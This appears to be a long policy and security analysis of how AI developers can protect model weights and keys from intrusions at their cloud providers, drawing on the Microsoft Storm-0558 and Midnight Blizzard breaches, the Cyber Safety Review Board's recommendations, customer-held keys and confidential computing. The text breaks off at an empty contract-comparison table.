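A developer that rents from a cloud can still lose its own passwords and keys, so it takes on the provider's risk while keeping some of its own. The model omits this because it treats the move as replacing one set of defences with another. It also treats every attack as equally skilled, although one determined intelligence service may be more dangerous than thousands of phishing emails.

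Failures at large companies also tend to cost more, because they spread. Geer and colleagues cite an industry study in which the median security incident cost $77,200 when it involved a single organisation and $999,500 when it involved several.

A provider can repair a shared service once for everyone, but size doesn't always make repairs faster. In a study of 300 companies that Geer and colleagues also cite, large companies typically took 157 days longer than small ones to fix three-quarters of the flaws that attackers had not yet exploited. Those companies were updating their own computers rather than repairing one shared service, so the figures are more relevant to older systems inside a provider, such as the test tenant through which Midnight Blizzard entered Microsoft.

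Competition between providers may not improve security. Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020) modelled companies that supply the systems behind financial markets, and found that competition lowered both their fees and their spending on security. Customers preferred several competing providers, but could be more vulnerable than with a single platform. If cloud computing works similarly, developers that move to smaller, cheaper hosts to avoid depending on the largest providers could end up less secure.

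In *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, Rosenzweig (2021) considered the risk manageable for most systems but called it a national security risk for government ones, citing US agencies' reliance on the same communications software. AI developers are private companies, but those with the most capable models are closer to the government case because foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to attack them.

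US officials have treated the issue mainly as a matter of providers' own security, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did when it criticised Microsoft.

A developer acting alone has good reason to choose whichever provider defends itself best. If five developers do the same, they end up with the same provider, and each has little reason to switch to a more expensive or weaker one to protect the other four. "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" (2003) recommended that governments address this kind of problem by limiting any one system's share. A 50% limit would change nothing in today's cloud market, where Amazon has the largest share, at 26%. It might affect identity services, but a government would first have to find out which ones the developers use.

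## What the Cyber Safety Review Board asked for and what Microsoft has done

In its 2024 review of the Exchange Online intrusion, the Cyber Safety Review Board made 25 recommendations, several of them about building sign-in systems in which one stolen key gives access to much less. It did not propose limiting any provider's market share. Microsoft is responding through the Secure Future Initiative, a security programme it had begun a few months before the review.

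### Why the Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate

The Cyber Safety Review Board gave seven reasons for its verdict:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that allowed the intrusion to succeed.
2. It did not notice the theft of its own signing key and learned of the intrusion from a customer.
3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. In 2021 it let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a laptop to its corporate network without noticing that an intruder had already compromised the laptop.
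5. It left inaccurate public statements about the theft uncorrected for months.
6. A different state's hackers got into its email, source code and internal systems, as it disclosed in early 2024.
7. So many essential services depend on its products that it has to meet the highest standards.

The Board accepted that any one of these failings might be understandable, but thought that together they showed a failure of governance and culture. Security researchers link Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and many other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, whose SecurID login codes tens of millions of people used. The Board found that other large providers reworked their sign-in systems in response to Aurora, while Microsoft had not given this work enough priority. This comparison is the strongest part of the Board's case, because Microsoft could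 otherwise argue that no company can hold off a determined state forever.

The Russian intrusion is weaker support because the Board did not investigate it. But the intrusion involved an old test account without multi-factor authentication, which fits the pattern the Board described.

The Board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a security plan with specific timelines, and that the company consider holding back new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements. It quoted a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told all of Microsoft's staff to choose security over new features.

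### How the recommended practices limit a stolen key

The Board listed eight practices for sign-in systems. Each was already in use by at least one major provider, and the Board judged that each would have helped prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion.

With stateful tokens, the provider records every token it issues, and its services refuse any token not in the record. This check would have led Exchange Online to refuse Storm-0558's forged tokens, because Microsoft's sign-in system had never issued them. The record does not protect outside services that accept the provider's tokens.

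If a provider automatically replaces its keys every month, as the Board suggested, a copied key soon stops working. Storm-0558 used a seven-year-old key. But frequent replacement does little against an intruder who stays inside the signing system and can copy each new key.

If each business customer had its own key, and Exchange Online accepted only that key for the customer's mail, Storm-0558 would have needed 22 keys to read mail at 22 organisations. Separate keys would do the most to protect AI developers that share an identity provider, because a thief would need one for each developer. They would help much less if the provider stored them all in one place.

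**Isolated key storage.** A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that can sign tokens without releasing the key. An intruder who took over a machine with access to the module could still use it to sign forged tokens, but only until the provider shut them out. The Board recognised that such modules may not scale to the largest systems and accepted other kinds of isolation.

An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, so tying each token to a particular request or session makes it useless to someone who copies it. This would not by itself have stopped Storm-0558, because a thief with the signing key can make a token for their own session. The Board noted that this protection would have spared investigators the time they spent looking for copied tokens.

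The other three practices are simpler. If all the provider's services use the same software to check tokens, one team's mistake is less likely to create a gap like the one in Exchange Online. If logs link every token to the sign-in it came from, customers can trace what an intruder did. A provider can also hide data in genuine tokens so that a forgery without it raises an alarm, though a careful forger might copy that data too.

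Security logs can shorten the time a thief has to use a stolen key. Microsoft charged for such logs until recently, and the Board wanted providers to stop doing so. It recommended that providers log all access to customers' business data, including access by the provider itself, and let customers see at least six months of those logs for free. Records of the provider's own access matter most to an AI developer, because an intruder inside the provider may leave no other trace that the developer can see.

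The Board also recommended that providers keep records of access to their signing keys while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. Two years could have been too short for the 2016 key. Its certificate expired in April 2021, so if the two years ran from that date, Microsoft could have deleted the records in April 2023, a month before the first known mailbox access. The Board suggested keeping some especially valuable logs for ten years or more.

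### How Google, Amazon and Oracle differ

Google uses recorded tokens as much as it can. It enters each one in a database with a unique identifier so that it can later confirm it issued the token. It also shortened the validity period for tokens it does not record, and it replaces keys automatically where possible.

Amazon's scheme for signing requests to AWS avoids such tokens. Each user or role has its own secret key, which the customer's software uses to derive narrower keys for signing requests. Each signature authorises one specific action, so someone who copied a signed request could only repeat that action. Oracle requires each customer to sign every request with its own key pair.

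Stealing one of these Amazon or Oracle keys would give a thief at most one customer's access, while the key stolen from Microsoft could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox. But a developer that signs its staff in to AWS through Entra ID loses part of this protection.

The Board's descriptions of the three designs come from its meetings with the companies, which compete with Microsoft, and the Board does not describe any tests of its own. Even a good sign-in design does not prevent other mistakes. Oracle's AttachMe flaw, for example, was a missing permission check, which no signature could make up for.

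### The Secure Future Initiative, report by report

Microsoft promised quarterly progress reports, according to Practical 365, but the first four came out seven or eight months apart.

Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) covered the most urgent repair, which was to the signing keys for Entra ID and personal accounts. In its public and US government clouds, Microsoft had moved the keys into hardware security modules that also generated and automatically replaced them. It had also deleted 5.75 million inactive tenants and 730,000 unused applications, the kind of leftovers Midnight Blizzard had used to get in.

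Microsoft also had senior leaders review the initiative every week, tied part of their pay to security, and made security part of every employee's performance review. This is close to what the Board had asked of the chief executive and directors.

In April 2025 Microsoft reported that it had moved the service that signs tokens for personal accounts to machines that use confidential computing, and that it was moving Entra ID's signing service too. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), these changes help block the routes it suspects Storm-0558 used, but nobody can confirm this while the theft remains unexplained.

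By November 2025, Microsoft had moved about 95% of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens. The online summary of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) emphasises a wider set of measures, including AI tools and preparation for quantum computers.

| | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 (summary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives at target | No count | None reported | None reported | 3 |
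| Objectives nearing completion | No count | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Objectives with significant progress | No count | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Total objectives | No count | 28 | 28 | Not given |
| Entra ID tokens checked by standard software | 73% | 90% | Over 94% | Not given |
| Unused tenants removed so far | 5.75 million | 6.3 million | About 6.9 million | Not given |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in for staff | Not given | 92% | 99.6% | 99.97% |

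The token figures cover Microsoft's own applications. The sign-in figures are not strictly comparable, because Microsoft counted staff accounts in April 2025 and later combinations of users and devices.

The July 2026 count is hard to compare with earlier ones because the summary does not give the total number of objectives or identify the three that reached their target. If there are still 28 objectives, ten have yet to make significant progress by Microsoft's assessment. The number at or near completion has risen only from five to six since Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025). The earlier total is also uncertain, because Microsoft's page tracking progress as of that report lists 29 objectives, with a warning that they may change.

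Microsoft has also loosened the wording of its objectives. In May 2024, Microsoft (2024) matched its plans to the Board's recommendations and aimed for standard token-checking software across "100% of applications" and stronger validation for all identity tokens. The later page gives the same objectives without the percentages. Microsoft explained in its first report that many of its standards would never reach 100%, because the amount of work keeps changing. That is reasonable for a company of its size, but it means an objective may reach its "target state" while some systems still fall short, and customers do not know which ones.

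The token-checking figure has a similar weakness. It counts tokens rather than applications, so busy services affect it far more than neglected ones, which an attacker may prefer. Three months after Microsoft reported 90%, Dirk-jan Mollema found the missing tenant check in the Azure AD Graph, an ageing interface. It is unclear whether that interface already used the standard software.

### Which recommendations Microsoft reports meeting

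| What the Board recommended | Latest position Microsoft has reported | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Replace signing keys automatically | Automatic in the public and US government clouds since September 2024; no interval given | Done |
| Isolate signing keys | Keys in hardware modules; about 95% of Entra ID signing machines moved by November 2025 | Nearly done |
| Use the same token-checking software everywhere | Over 94% of Entra ID tokens within Microsoft | Nearly done |
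| Check tokens against a record | "High coverage for critical tokens"; no figure | Partly done |
| Hide data in tokens to expose forgeries | In limited use in September 2024 | Partly done |
| Publish all cloud flaws as CVEs | 53 entries for cloud flaws that needed no customer action, January to November 2025 | Partly done |
| Give customers six months of free logs | Adopted as a goal in 2024 for "appropriate logs"; later progress figures cover internal logs | Unclear |
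| Give each customer a separate key | Keys divided up "for many key types" | Not reported |
| Tie tokens to a session | No objective | Not mentioned |
| Link tokens from the same sign-in | No objective | Not mentioned |
| Hold back new features | Not among the actions Microsoft matched to the recommendations | Not mentioned |

The last rows list work that Microsoft has not reported, some of which it may have done outside the initiative.

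For AI developers, the most important gap concerns separate customer keys. Microsoft's objective is "fine-grained partitioning", which means dividing keys so that each one covers less. Microsoft says this limits the damage if someone compromises one division, but doesn't say whether a division is a region, a type of account or a single customer. In its progress note, Microsoft describes scope as "limited for sensitive keys", which could mean that sensitive keys now cover less or that Microsoft has divided up fewer of them.

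Microsoft could argue that it is following the recommendation, since the Board allowed equivalent measures and mentioned keys for individual customers only "in some cases". There may also be practical reasons not to give every customer its own key, because a provider with millions of tenants would need to store and regularly replace millions of keys. But until Microsoft explains how it divides keys among customers, AI developers that use Entra ID should assume that one stolen key could expose several of them.

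Microsoft's logging goal is also narrower than the Board's recommendation. Microsoft promised customers "appropriate logs", while the Board wanted records of all access to business data, explicitly including the provider's own access. In November 2025 Microsoft reported that over 72% of its services fully met its standard logging format. This helps its own investigators, who in 2023 lacked the records to work out how the key was stolen.

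Microsoft has become more open about cloud flaws that customers do not have to fix. It used to publish no CVE entries for them and now commits to publishing entries for the more serious ones only, though the entries can be almost empty.

Microsoft has found it harder to fix how it notifies victims. The Board found that some of Storm-0558's victims took Microsoft's warnings for spam, and some customers doubted the Midnight Blizzard notices too. Microsoft has since set up an office to improve its messages to customers during incidents, which may be why its notice about Connect Health was fuller.

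### Who checks Microsoft's figures

Microsoft produced every progress figure above. To avoid relying on providers' own accounts, the Board had recommended that CISA check each year which of the practices the major cloud providers serving the government had adopted. CISA would publish the results and name any company that refused to provide information.

CISA does not appear to have published such a review of any provider. When Microsoft matched its plans to the Board's recommendations, it marked this one as not applicable to itself or other cloud providers. That is correct, because the task belongs to CISA, but Microsoft could still hire an outside auditor to check the same list and publish the findings.

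A government review now looks less likely than it did in 2024. MeriTalk reported that the three people who led CISA's Secure by Design programme, which pressed software companies to build safer products, left the agency in 2025. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2026) from CSC 2.0, a project that tracks US cyber policy, warned that the country's ability to protect itself from cyber threats was "stalling".

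After an executive order, NIST issued recommendations on protecting tokens, covering key management and token checks. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal systems* reports that NIST found overly broad keys had increased the damage from a single compromise where many customers share an identity service. This finding supports the Board's case for narrower keys. However, customers cannot tell from the guidance whether their provider has followed it.

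Outside opinion of the initiative is mixed. Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, reported in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) seeing significant effort by Microsoft to remove outdated technology and improve basic security. Practical 365 found it hard to tell from the outside whether the programme was working. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*, the initiative's six areas of work appear to respond directly to Microsoft's recent security failures, and all six cover at least part of the Midnight Blizzard attack.

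Microsoft calls its Secure Future Initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history, equivalent to 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected this claim because Microsoft had not halted development of its main products, whereas it had to do so during its security drive 22 years earlier, but accepted that the company seemed sincere about improving.

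The Board had suggested that Microsoft prioritize security work over new cloud features for a time, which is milder than a halt. Microsoft said in a September 2024 post that consistent progress matters more than "perfection" (the quotation marks are Microsoft's). This is a fair standard for most security work, and Microsoft has made substantial repairs to its signing system since 2023. The standard is harder to accept for the signing keys themselves, where a single remaining gap could be enough for an attacker.

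With so few deadlines, progress is hard to judge. The Board wanted a public plan with specific timelines, but the only completion date in Microsoft's summaries is a 2029 goal for moving critical products to quantum-resistant encryption.

### Using AI to find the provider's own flaws

Microsoft now uses AI to look for flaws before attackers find them. Its main scanner, codenamed MDASH, uses several AI models to search source code for flaws, confirm them and rank them by urgency. By June 2026 Microsoft had built it into work on Windows, Azure and its identity systems.

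According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a second system builds on MDASH by also examining a cloud service's identity settings, network layout and behaviour while running. It looks for combinations of weaknesses that a check of any one layer would miss. The 2023 intrusion depended on such a combination: an old key that Microsoft still trusted and a missing check in Exchange Online.

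Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the second system's findings, so it raises few false alarms. Engineers soon stop reading a tool's warnings if most are wrong. The confirmation rate does not measure how many flaws the system misses. A better test would be to run it on old versions of Microsoft's services and see whether it finds the Exchange Online and actor token flaws, but Microsoft has not reported doing this.

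People outside Microsoft still find many of the flaws in its products. The company's own researchers discovered just over 48% of the vulnerabilities it published between January and November 2025. Outside researchers found 180 more in its cloud and AI products during a hacking contest that Microsoft ran.

Attackers can use similar tools. If Midnight Blizzard copied the source code it accessed in 2024, it can now search that code with much better AI models than it had then. Microsoft should still have the advantage, because it can also scan its current code, settings and live systems. But it has to fix the flaws it finds before an intruder finds them. In November 2025 it was meeting its shortened repair times for 72% of cloud vulnerabilities, about the same as the 73% it reported in April, although it had widened the programme in between.

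## Technical measures that keep weights and secrets out of a provider's reach

A developer can choose how much of its own security depends on its provider's sign-in system, even though it cannot repair that system. At Quillmoor, the invented developer with 2 terabytes of weights in rented storage, a single provider verifies staff identities, stores the weights, holds the decryption key and runs the machines. Quillmoor could take over some of those jobs or give them to an unconnected company.

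### Separate sign-in and stronger approval

Quillmoor's researchers use the same sign-in for email and weight storage, so a token forged for a researcher could open both. If the few people and programs that can reach the weights used a separate identity system, the weight environment would reject every token from the office system, genuine or forged.

This separation is easy to undo by accident. If researchers can reset a forgotten second login by email, anyone who can read a researcher's mail can take over that login. Quillmoor also has to maintain a second system that few of its staff know well, and if that system is run badly, it could be less secure than the provider's.

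A separate sign-in protects only the systems that rely on it. If the weights are in Azure, Entra ID still authenticates requests to Azure's control plane, so an intruder with forged Entra ID tokens could bypass Quillmoor's separate sign-in. It is most useful for guarding something stored outside the provider, such as the key that decrypts the weights.

A hardware sign-in key is a small device that proves its owner's identity with a private key that never leaves it. It works only with the genuine website, which defeats most phishing. Requiring one would probably have stopped Midnight Blizzard from entering Microsoft's test account with a guessed password, but it would not have stopped Storm-0558, whose forged tokens bypassed sign-in. The device would protect Quillmoor against an intruder at the provider only if Quillmoor's own system checked it.

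Anthropic and OpenAI require two or more people to approve access to their weights. This requirement would withstand a forger only if each approver signed the request with a hardware key and the signatures were checked on a machine that the provider does not run.

A training program can't wait for two people to approve each request, so they have to approve the program instead. Two engineers would sign off on a version of the code, and only that version could read the weights. Microsoft has a related control for its own engineers. In its November 2025 update, it reported that nearly all changes to its production code included a check that a real person was present.

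Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a leak. A key that expires after an hour is useless to a thief who finds it in an old support ticket. But an intruder who controls the machine that requests the credentials can keep requesting new ones. Programs that use these credentials also stop working if the issuing service is down for longer than the credentials last.

Quillmoor would still need a way in if its main identity provider failed or was compromised. Emergency accounts that do not use that provider would let Quillmoor lock the weight storage and cut off everyone else. They work best in a cloud with its own sign-in, such as AWS, where Quillmoor could disconnect an outside identity provider. But these accounts are powerful, and staff may forget about them because they are rarely used. Cloudflare's staff forgot about the service account that let in its second intruder. Quillmoor could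 keep the accounts' hardware keys in a safe, test the accounts regularly and set an alarm for every sign-in.

### Who holds the encryption key

Cloud systems usually encrypt large files in two steps. A program encrypts the weights with a data key, encrypts the data key with a master key, and stores the encrypted data key beside the weights. Anyone who can use the master key can decrypt the data key and then the weights.

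By default, the provider manages the master key. This costs the customer no effort but adds no barrier against someone with a forged token.

The master key that Quillmoor created inside the provider's key management service adds a second permission check and a record of each use. But *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a design guide for running models on machines the developer does not trust, gives an example in which an intruder takes over the developer's AWS administrator account. The intruder finds the encrypted weights and the key, then uses "a simple policy edit" to gain permission to decrypt the weights.

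The key service both holds the master key and enforces the policy. An intruder inside the service could therefore have it unlock the data key, as it does for legitimate users, without editing the policy or copying the master key.

Only a key held outside the provider's systems keeps stored weights from an intruder in those systems. If Quillmoor kept the master key on its own hardware, or with an unrelated company, the provider would hold the encrypted weights and an encrypted data key but couldn't decrypt either. Quillmoor's own program should do the decrypting, because if the provider's storage service did it, an intruder there could copy the data key while it was decrypted.

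The drawback is that Quillmoor would have to run a key service well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that building one is difficult, since the service must protect its keys, communicate safely over an outside network and recognise which machines to trust. If Quillmoor lost the master key, it would lose the weights. If the service went offline, machines could not load the model.

For particularly risky models with strictly controlled access, the guide suggests considering a key service that stays offline until someone needs to decrypt the weights. This would suit an unreleased model better than one that serves customers all day.

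Quillmoor could also have its training program encrypt each copy it saves with a public master key, which cannot decrypt the copies. A thief who stole the program's secret could not read them. The program would need the private key only to resume after a crash, and Quillmoor could require a person to approve that use. However, a crash at night might then leave expensive machines idle until morning.

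Encrypting the weights does not protect an unencrypted backup left elsewhere. A thief can also keep encrypted weights for years in case the key leaks or someone finds a better way to break the encryption.

Ordinary encryption cannot protect a model's weights while the model runs, because the processor needs them decrypted. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but it was still too slow for large AI models in 2025, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

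### Limits on the provider's staff

Providers can make it harder for their own staff, or someone using a staff account, to read customers' data on the host. AWS builds its rented machines on the Nitro System, which combines purpose-built cards, a security chip and a stripped-down virtualisation layer. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that nobody at AWS can log in to these machines or read their memory. Administrators maintain them through a restricted set of commands, none of which can open customer data.

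AWS paid NCC Group, a British security company, to review seven claims about the design of its Nitro System, including that no employee can log in and that the system always records administrators' access. The German edition of the review, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), concluded that the design fully supports all seven.

The two reviewers worked mainly from interviews with Nitro's engineers and from design documents that AWS provided. They did no hands-on testing and did not check whether AWS had built the system as designed. The review also excluded several parts that matter in a provider-level intrusion:

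- AWS's general control plane for rented machines
- the virtualisation layer's code and the software on the Nitro cards
- the cards themselves
- the physical security of the data centres

The review is therefore good evidence that AWS designed its administrative commands to keep staff away from customer data. It is weak evidence of protection against an intruder who finds a programming mistake, and no evidence of protection against one who uses the control plane to change a customer's permissions. Liguori's list of the seven confirmed claims is accurate, but the word "affirmation" could lead a customer to expect more testing than NCC Group did.

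According to the review, AWS limits how many machines one person's access can affect, and its administrative tokens expire quickly. Redford and Kuan say the damage from a malicious administrator should therefore resemble a minor hardware failure.

AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* says that several people must approve each change to Nitro's code and that AWS releases changes in stages. In a presentation, AWS (2026) also pointed to the newer Nitro Isolation Engine, mathematical proofs of correctness, and service terms that make the limits on staff access legally binding. A proof can rule out many programming errors in the code it covers, but it does not cover a customer's own permission settings.

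When a customer uses Google's Access Approval or Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, the provider's employees must get the customer's approval before opening its data. This can catch a careless employee or a thief using an employee's account through the normal support process. It does not stop an intruder who bypasses that process, and waiting for approval can delay urgent repairs.

### Confidential computing for AI chips

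Confidential computing protects weights in use by running the model in a sealed part of the hardware that the host's software cannot read. The developer does not have to take the provider's word for it, because the hardware produces signed evidence of what it is running. Checking this evidence is called attestation. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, attestation controls the release of the key:

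1. The hardware records a fingerprint of the software as it starts.
2. It signs a report containing the fingerprint and a one-time public key.
3. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software.
4. If they match, the service encrypts the data key with the one-time public key, so that only the sealed environment can unlock it.

On Nvidia's recent chips, the protection also covers the chip's memory and the connections between chips. The main processor and the AI chip each supply evidence.

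According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, this should prevent anyone with privileged access to the host, storage, network or data centre from seeing model weights through the platform's normal controls. The document excludes physical attacks, side channels (clues such as timing that leak data indirectly), flaws in the software that runs the model and a compromised administrator of the key service. The provider can still switch the machine off.

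The software inside the sealed environment becomes the most attractive target because it handles the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party be able to inspect its source code and rebuild the program to confirm that nobody has added anything. Developers also have to remove old versions from the approved list. Otherwise an intruder could run an old version with a known flaw, receive the key because that version is still approved, and use the flaw to extract the weights.

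Customers may still have to trust the provider to some extent. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), which describes a test of Nvidia's H100 chip by Stanford's Hazy Research group, notes that customers who want protection from the cloud provider itself need virtual machine code they can inspect, or their own virtualisation software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security study of Nvidia's system, notes that the protected virtual machine has full authority to configure the AI chip, so a break in the main processor's protection can also undo the AI chip's protection.

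Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, already offers a service of this kind called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that Model Vault Encrypted uses an attestation service run by Intel, so the cloud operator does not attest to its own systems. Meta uses confidential computing to protect users' messages in Private Processing, its system for handling WhatsApp users' AI requests. The guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic presents a design and does not describe how Anthropic serves Claude.

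### How much confidential computing slows a model

Developers have good reason to avoid confidential computing if it wastes expensive chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by running the same work with and without the protection on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips.

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one chip, with well-tuned software | Under 1% |
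| Answering requests on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests on eight chips | About 3% |
| Answering requests on one chip, with standard software | About 35–39% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

The main processor sends commands to the AI chip over an encrypted channel, which adds at least 12 microseconds to each command. In one test with about 181 commands per step, this made the work 2.4 times slower. Bundling the commands cut the slowdown to 4%. The slowdown is harder to avoid in training, because the chips constantly exchange data and have to encrypt it.

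Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown. But they also published their method and their unfavorable results, and they report that Nvidia separately found a similarly small slowdown for serving.

The slowdown is no longer a strong objection for serving models if a developer tunes its software. The case for training is less certain. A slowdown of 10–13% would add roughly 10 to 15 days to a 100-day run, and the test did not cover traffic between machines, though frontier training runs use thousands of them.

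### Attacks on confidential computing

Researchers broke parts of this protection several times in 2025 and 2026. Software-only attacks matter most in a provider-level intrusion, because an intruder who controls the host already has everything needed to run them.

*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines that lets whoever controls the host read and alter protected memory, or forge the attestation report, without physical access. A second paper, *SKYFALL*, shows that privileged software can also extract data from these machines through the processor's cache, a flaw that AMD recorded as CVE-2026-40671. Either attack would defeat the purpose of confidential computing on a vulnerable machine. A key service should refuse to release keys to machines that lack the latest fixes, but this helps only after someone has found and disclosed the flaw.

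Other attacks need physical access. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a device between a server's processor and its memory to observe the encrypted traffic. Their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They used it to extract a fully updated Intel machine's key for signing attestation reports. With that key, they could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and pass Nvidia's check as well. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks disclosed shortly before, worked only on an older type of memory.

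*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that uses a device with parts costing about $159. The device makes servers keep using old data as if it were current. The attacker needs one short visit to install it and can do the rest through software. On Intel machines, the researchers could read a victim's protected memory in the default mode and forge attestation for a machine of their own. They list data-centre staff, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get the access needed to install the device.

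AMD and Intel do not plan to fix TEE.fail, a physical attack on the DDR5 memory bus, in current products. Both companies' position is that their protection does not cover physical attacks (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025; Intel, 2025). Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory.

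These attacks require someone to open a server and install a device, which a remote intruder at a cloud provider usually cannot do, so confidential computing can still help against the intrusions that have actually happened. But an attacker who never enters the provider's buildings can break a machine they own and use its key to forge attestations that make other computers look trustworthy. If Quillmoor's key service accepted any genuine Intel machine, it might send the data key to a computer the attacker controls.

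Quillmoor can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to specific processors at known sites, so that the thief would need access to one of Quillmoor's own machines. Chuang and colleagues recommend this among other remedies, and several blockchain projects are already adopting such checks.

Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a user's connection from a genuine protected machine to a compromised one without the user noticing, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing, among other systems. Like the problem with forged reports, it arises because attestation identifies the software but not where the machine is.

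### Separate sites and isolated regions

An isolated region is a part of a cloud that runs apart from the rest, with its own signing keys and sometimes its own staff. Past incidents suggest that isolation protects against failures in the main service. The actor token flaw that Dirk-jan Mollema found probably could not have reached Microsoft's national clouds. When an intruder took the contact details of nearly everyone who used Okta's support system, customers in two high-security government environments were unaffected because they used a separate support system.

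Isolation did not stop Midnight Blizzard from signing in to a Department of Veterans Affairs test environment in Microsoft's separate government platform, because the group had a working password. Isolation also does not help if administrators in the main cloud can manage the isolated region.

Such regions mainly serve governments, but a developer could get a similar effect by keeping its most sensitive models at a separate site. The data centres that Anthropic plans to lease through Anthropic Direct could be such a site if Anthropic runs their control plane and sign-in itself. A dedicated site would also make it practical to list every processor that may receive a key.

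The main drawback of a separate site is that a developer can't sell a model through Amazon or Google without putting a copy of the weights in their data centers. The developer could still keep unreleased models on the separate site and move each one to the large clouds at launch. That would protect a model during the months when a thief would gain the greatest lead from copying it. The developer could not rent extra chips for the site at short notice, and it would need its own staff to do the work the provider used to do.

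### What developers say they use

Anthropic published its fullest list of security controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. It reported more than 100 controls, including two-party authorisation, tighter change management, a list of approved programs for staff computers and "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. It eventually wants these limits to be low enough that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to copy a model before being noticed. Such limits do not slow an intruder who makes a copy on the provider's side, as in the Quillmoor example.

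These controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a government, whereas Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard, which both broke into Microsoft's systems, are linked to states. Anthropic's announcement also does not mention where the company keeps its encryption keys or whether its approvers sign in through a separate identity system, the two details that would matter most in a provider-level intrusion.

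OpenAI's 2024 account lists similar measures, which relied on Entra ID and Azure's own checks. OpenAI has called confidential computing promising, but that does not establish that it uses the technology for weights.

Providers also apply these measures to themselves. Microsoft has moved most of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens to confidential computing, and it requires staff to use locked-down devices to reach production systems. According to its July 2026 summary, Microsoft is also using a security chip, Azure Integrated HSM, to better protect cryptographic keys, and is publishing more of the chip's software so that outsiders can inspect it.

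### Each measure against the four starting points

Quillmoor's strongest combination of measures would be to hold the key outside the provider and release it only to listed machines running approved software. An intruder who started with a forged identity, a leaked secret or access to the control plane would get only unreadable files. An intruder who controlled the host would also need physical access to the machine or a flaw in its hardware protection.

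| Measure | Forged staff identity | Leaked secret | Control plane | Host or its operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sign-in for weight access | Stops it where the provider's tokens do not work | Little help | Helps only if it guards something outside the provider | No help |
| Hardware sign-in keys | Help only if a system outside the provider checks them | Stop stolen staff passwords, but not programs' secrets | No help | No help |
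| Approval by two people | Helps only if a system outside the provider checks it | Helps for staff, but not for programs that run unattended | No help if the provider enforces the rule | No help |
| Short-lived credentials | No help | Limit how long the secret works | No help | No help |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow the copy if it leaves through the developer's network | Same | No help | No help |
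| Developer's key inside the provider | Helps if the forged account cannot use the key | Same | Little help | No help |
| Customer-held key | Protects stored weights if the key service does not trust the provider's sign-in | Protects them unless the secret also opens the key service | Protects stored weights | Protects stored weights, but not weights in use |
| Limits on the provider's staff | No help | No help | Little help | Help against staff and stolen staff accounts |
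| Confidential computing with a customer-held key | Releases the key only to approved software | Same | Same | Protects weights in use, except against hardware flaws and physical attacks |
| Isolated region or separate site | Helps if it has its own signing keys | Little help | Helps if it has its own control plane | Helps if the developer controls the building and its staff |

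## Contracts, incident notice, security standards and law

Quillmoor could keep its encryption key away from its provider, but it would have to rely on its contract and the law to inspect the provider's signing system or make the provider disclose an intrusion.

Large developers negotiate their own contracts and keep most of the terms secret. The public parts of Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google and Microsoft mainly concern how much Anthropic must pay and when it may leave. The providers publish their standard terms for other customers, and negotiations probably start from these.

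### What the standard terms promise

In its Customer Agreement, AWS (2026) promises to use "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure Your Content" but does not warrant that the content will be secure. An intrusion is therefore not automatically a breach of contract. A customer would have to show that AWS's precautions were unreasonable, and AWS would hold most of the evidence.

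Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* and Microsoft's April 2025 data protection addendum (Microsoft, 2025) contain more detail. Amazon makes its commitments on breach notice and audits in a similar addendum. The AWS entries on those subjects below come from the version for its European Sovereign Cloud (AWS, 2025), a separate cloud that only staff in the EU operate.

| Subject | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft, April 2025 |
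|---|---|---|---|
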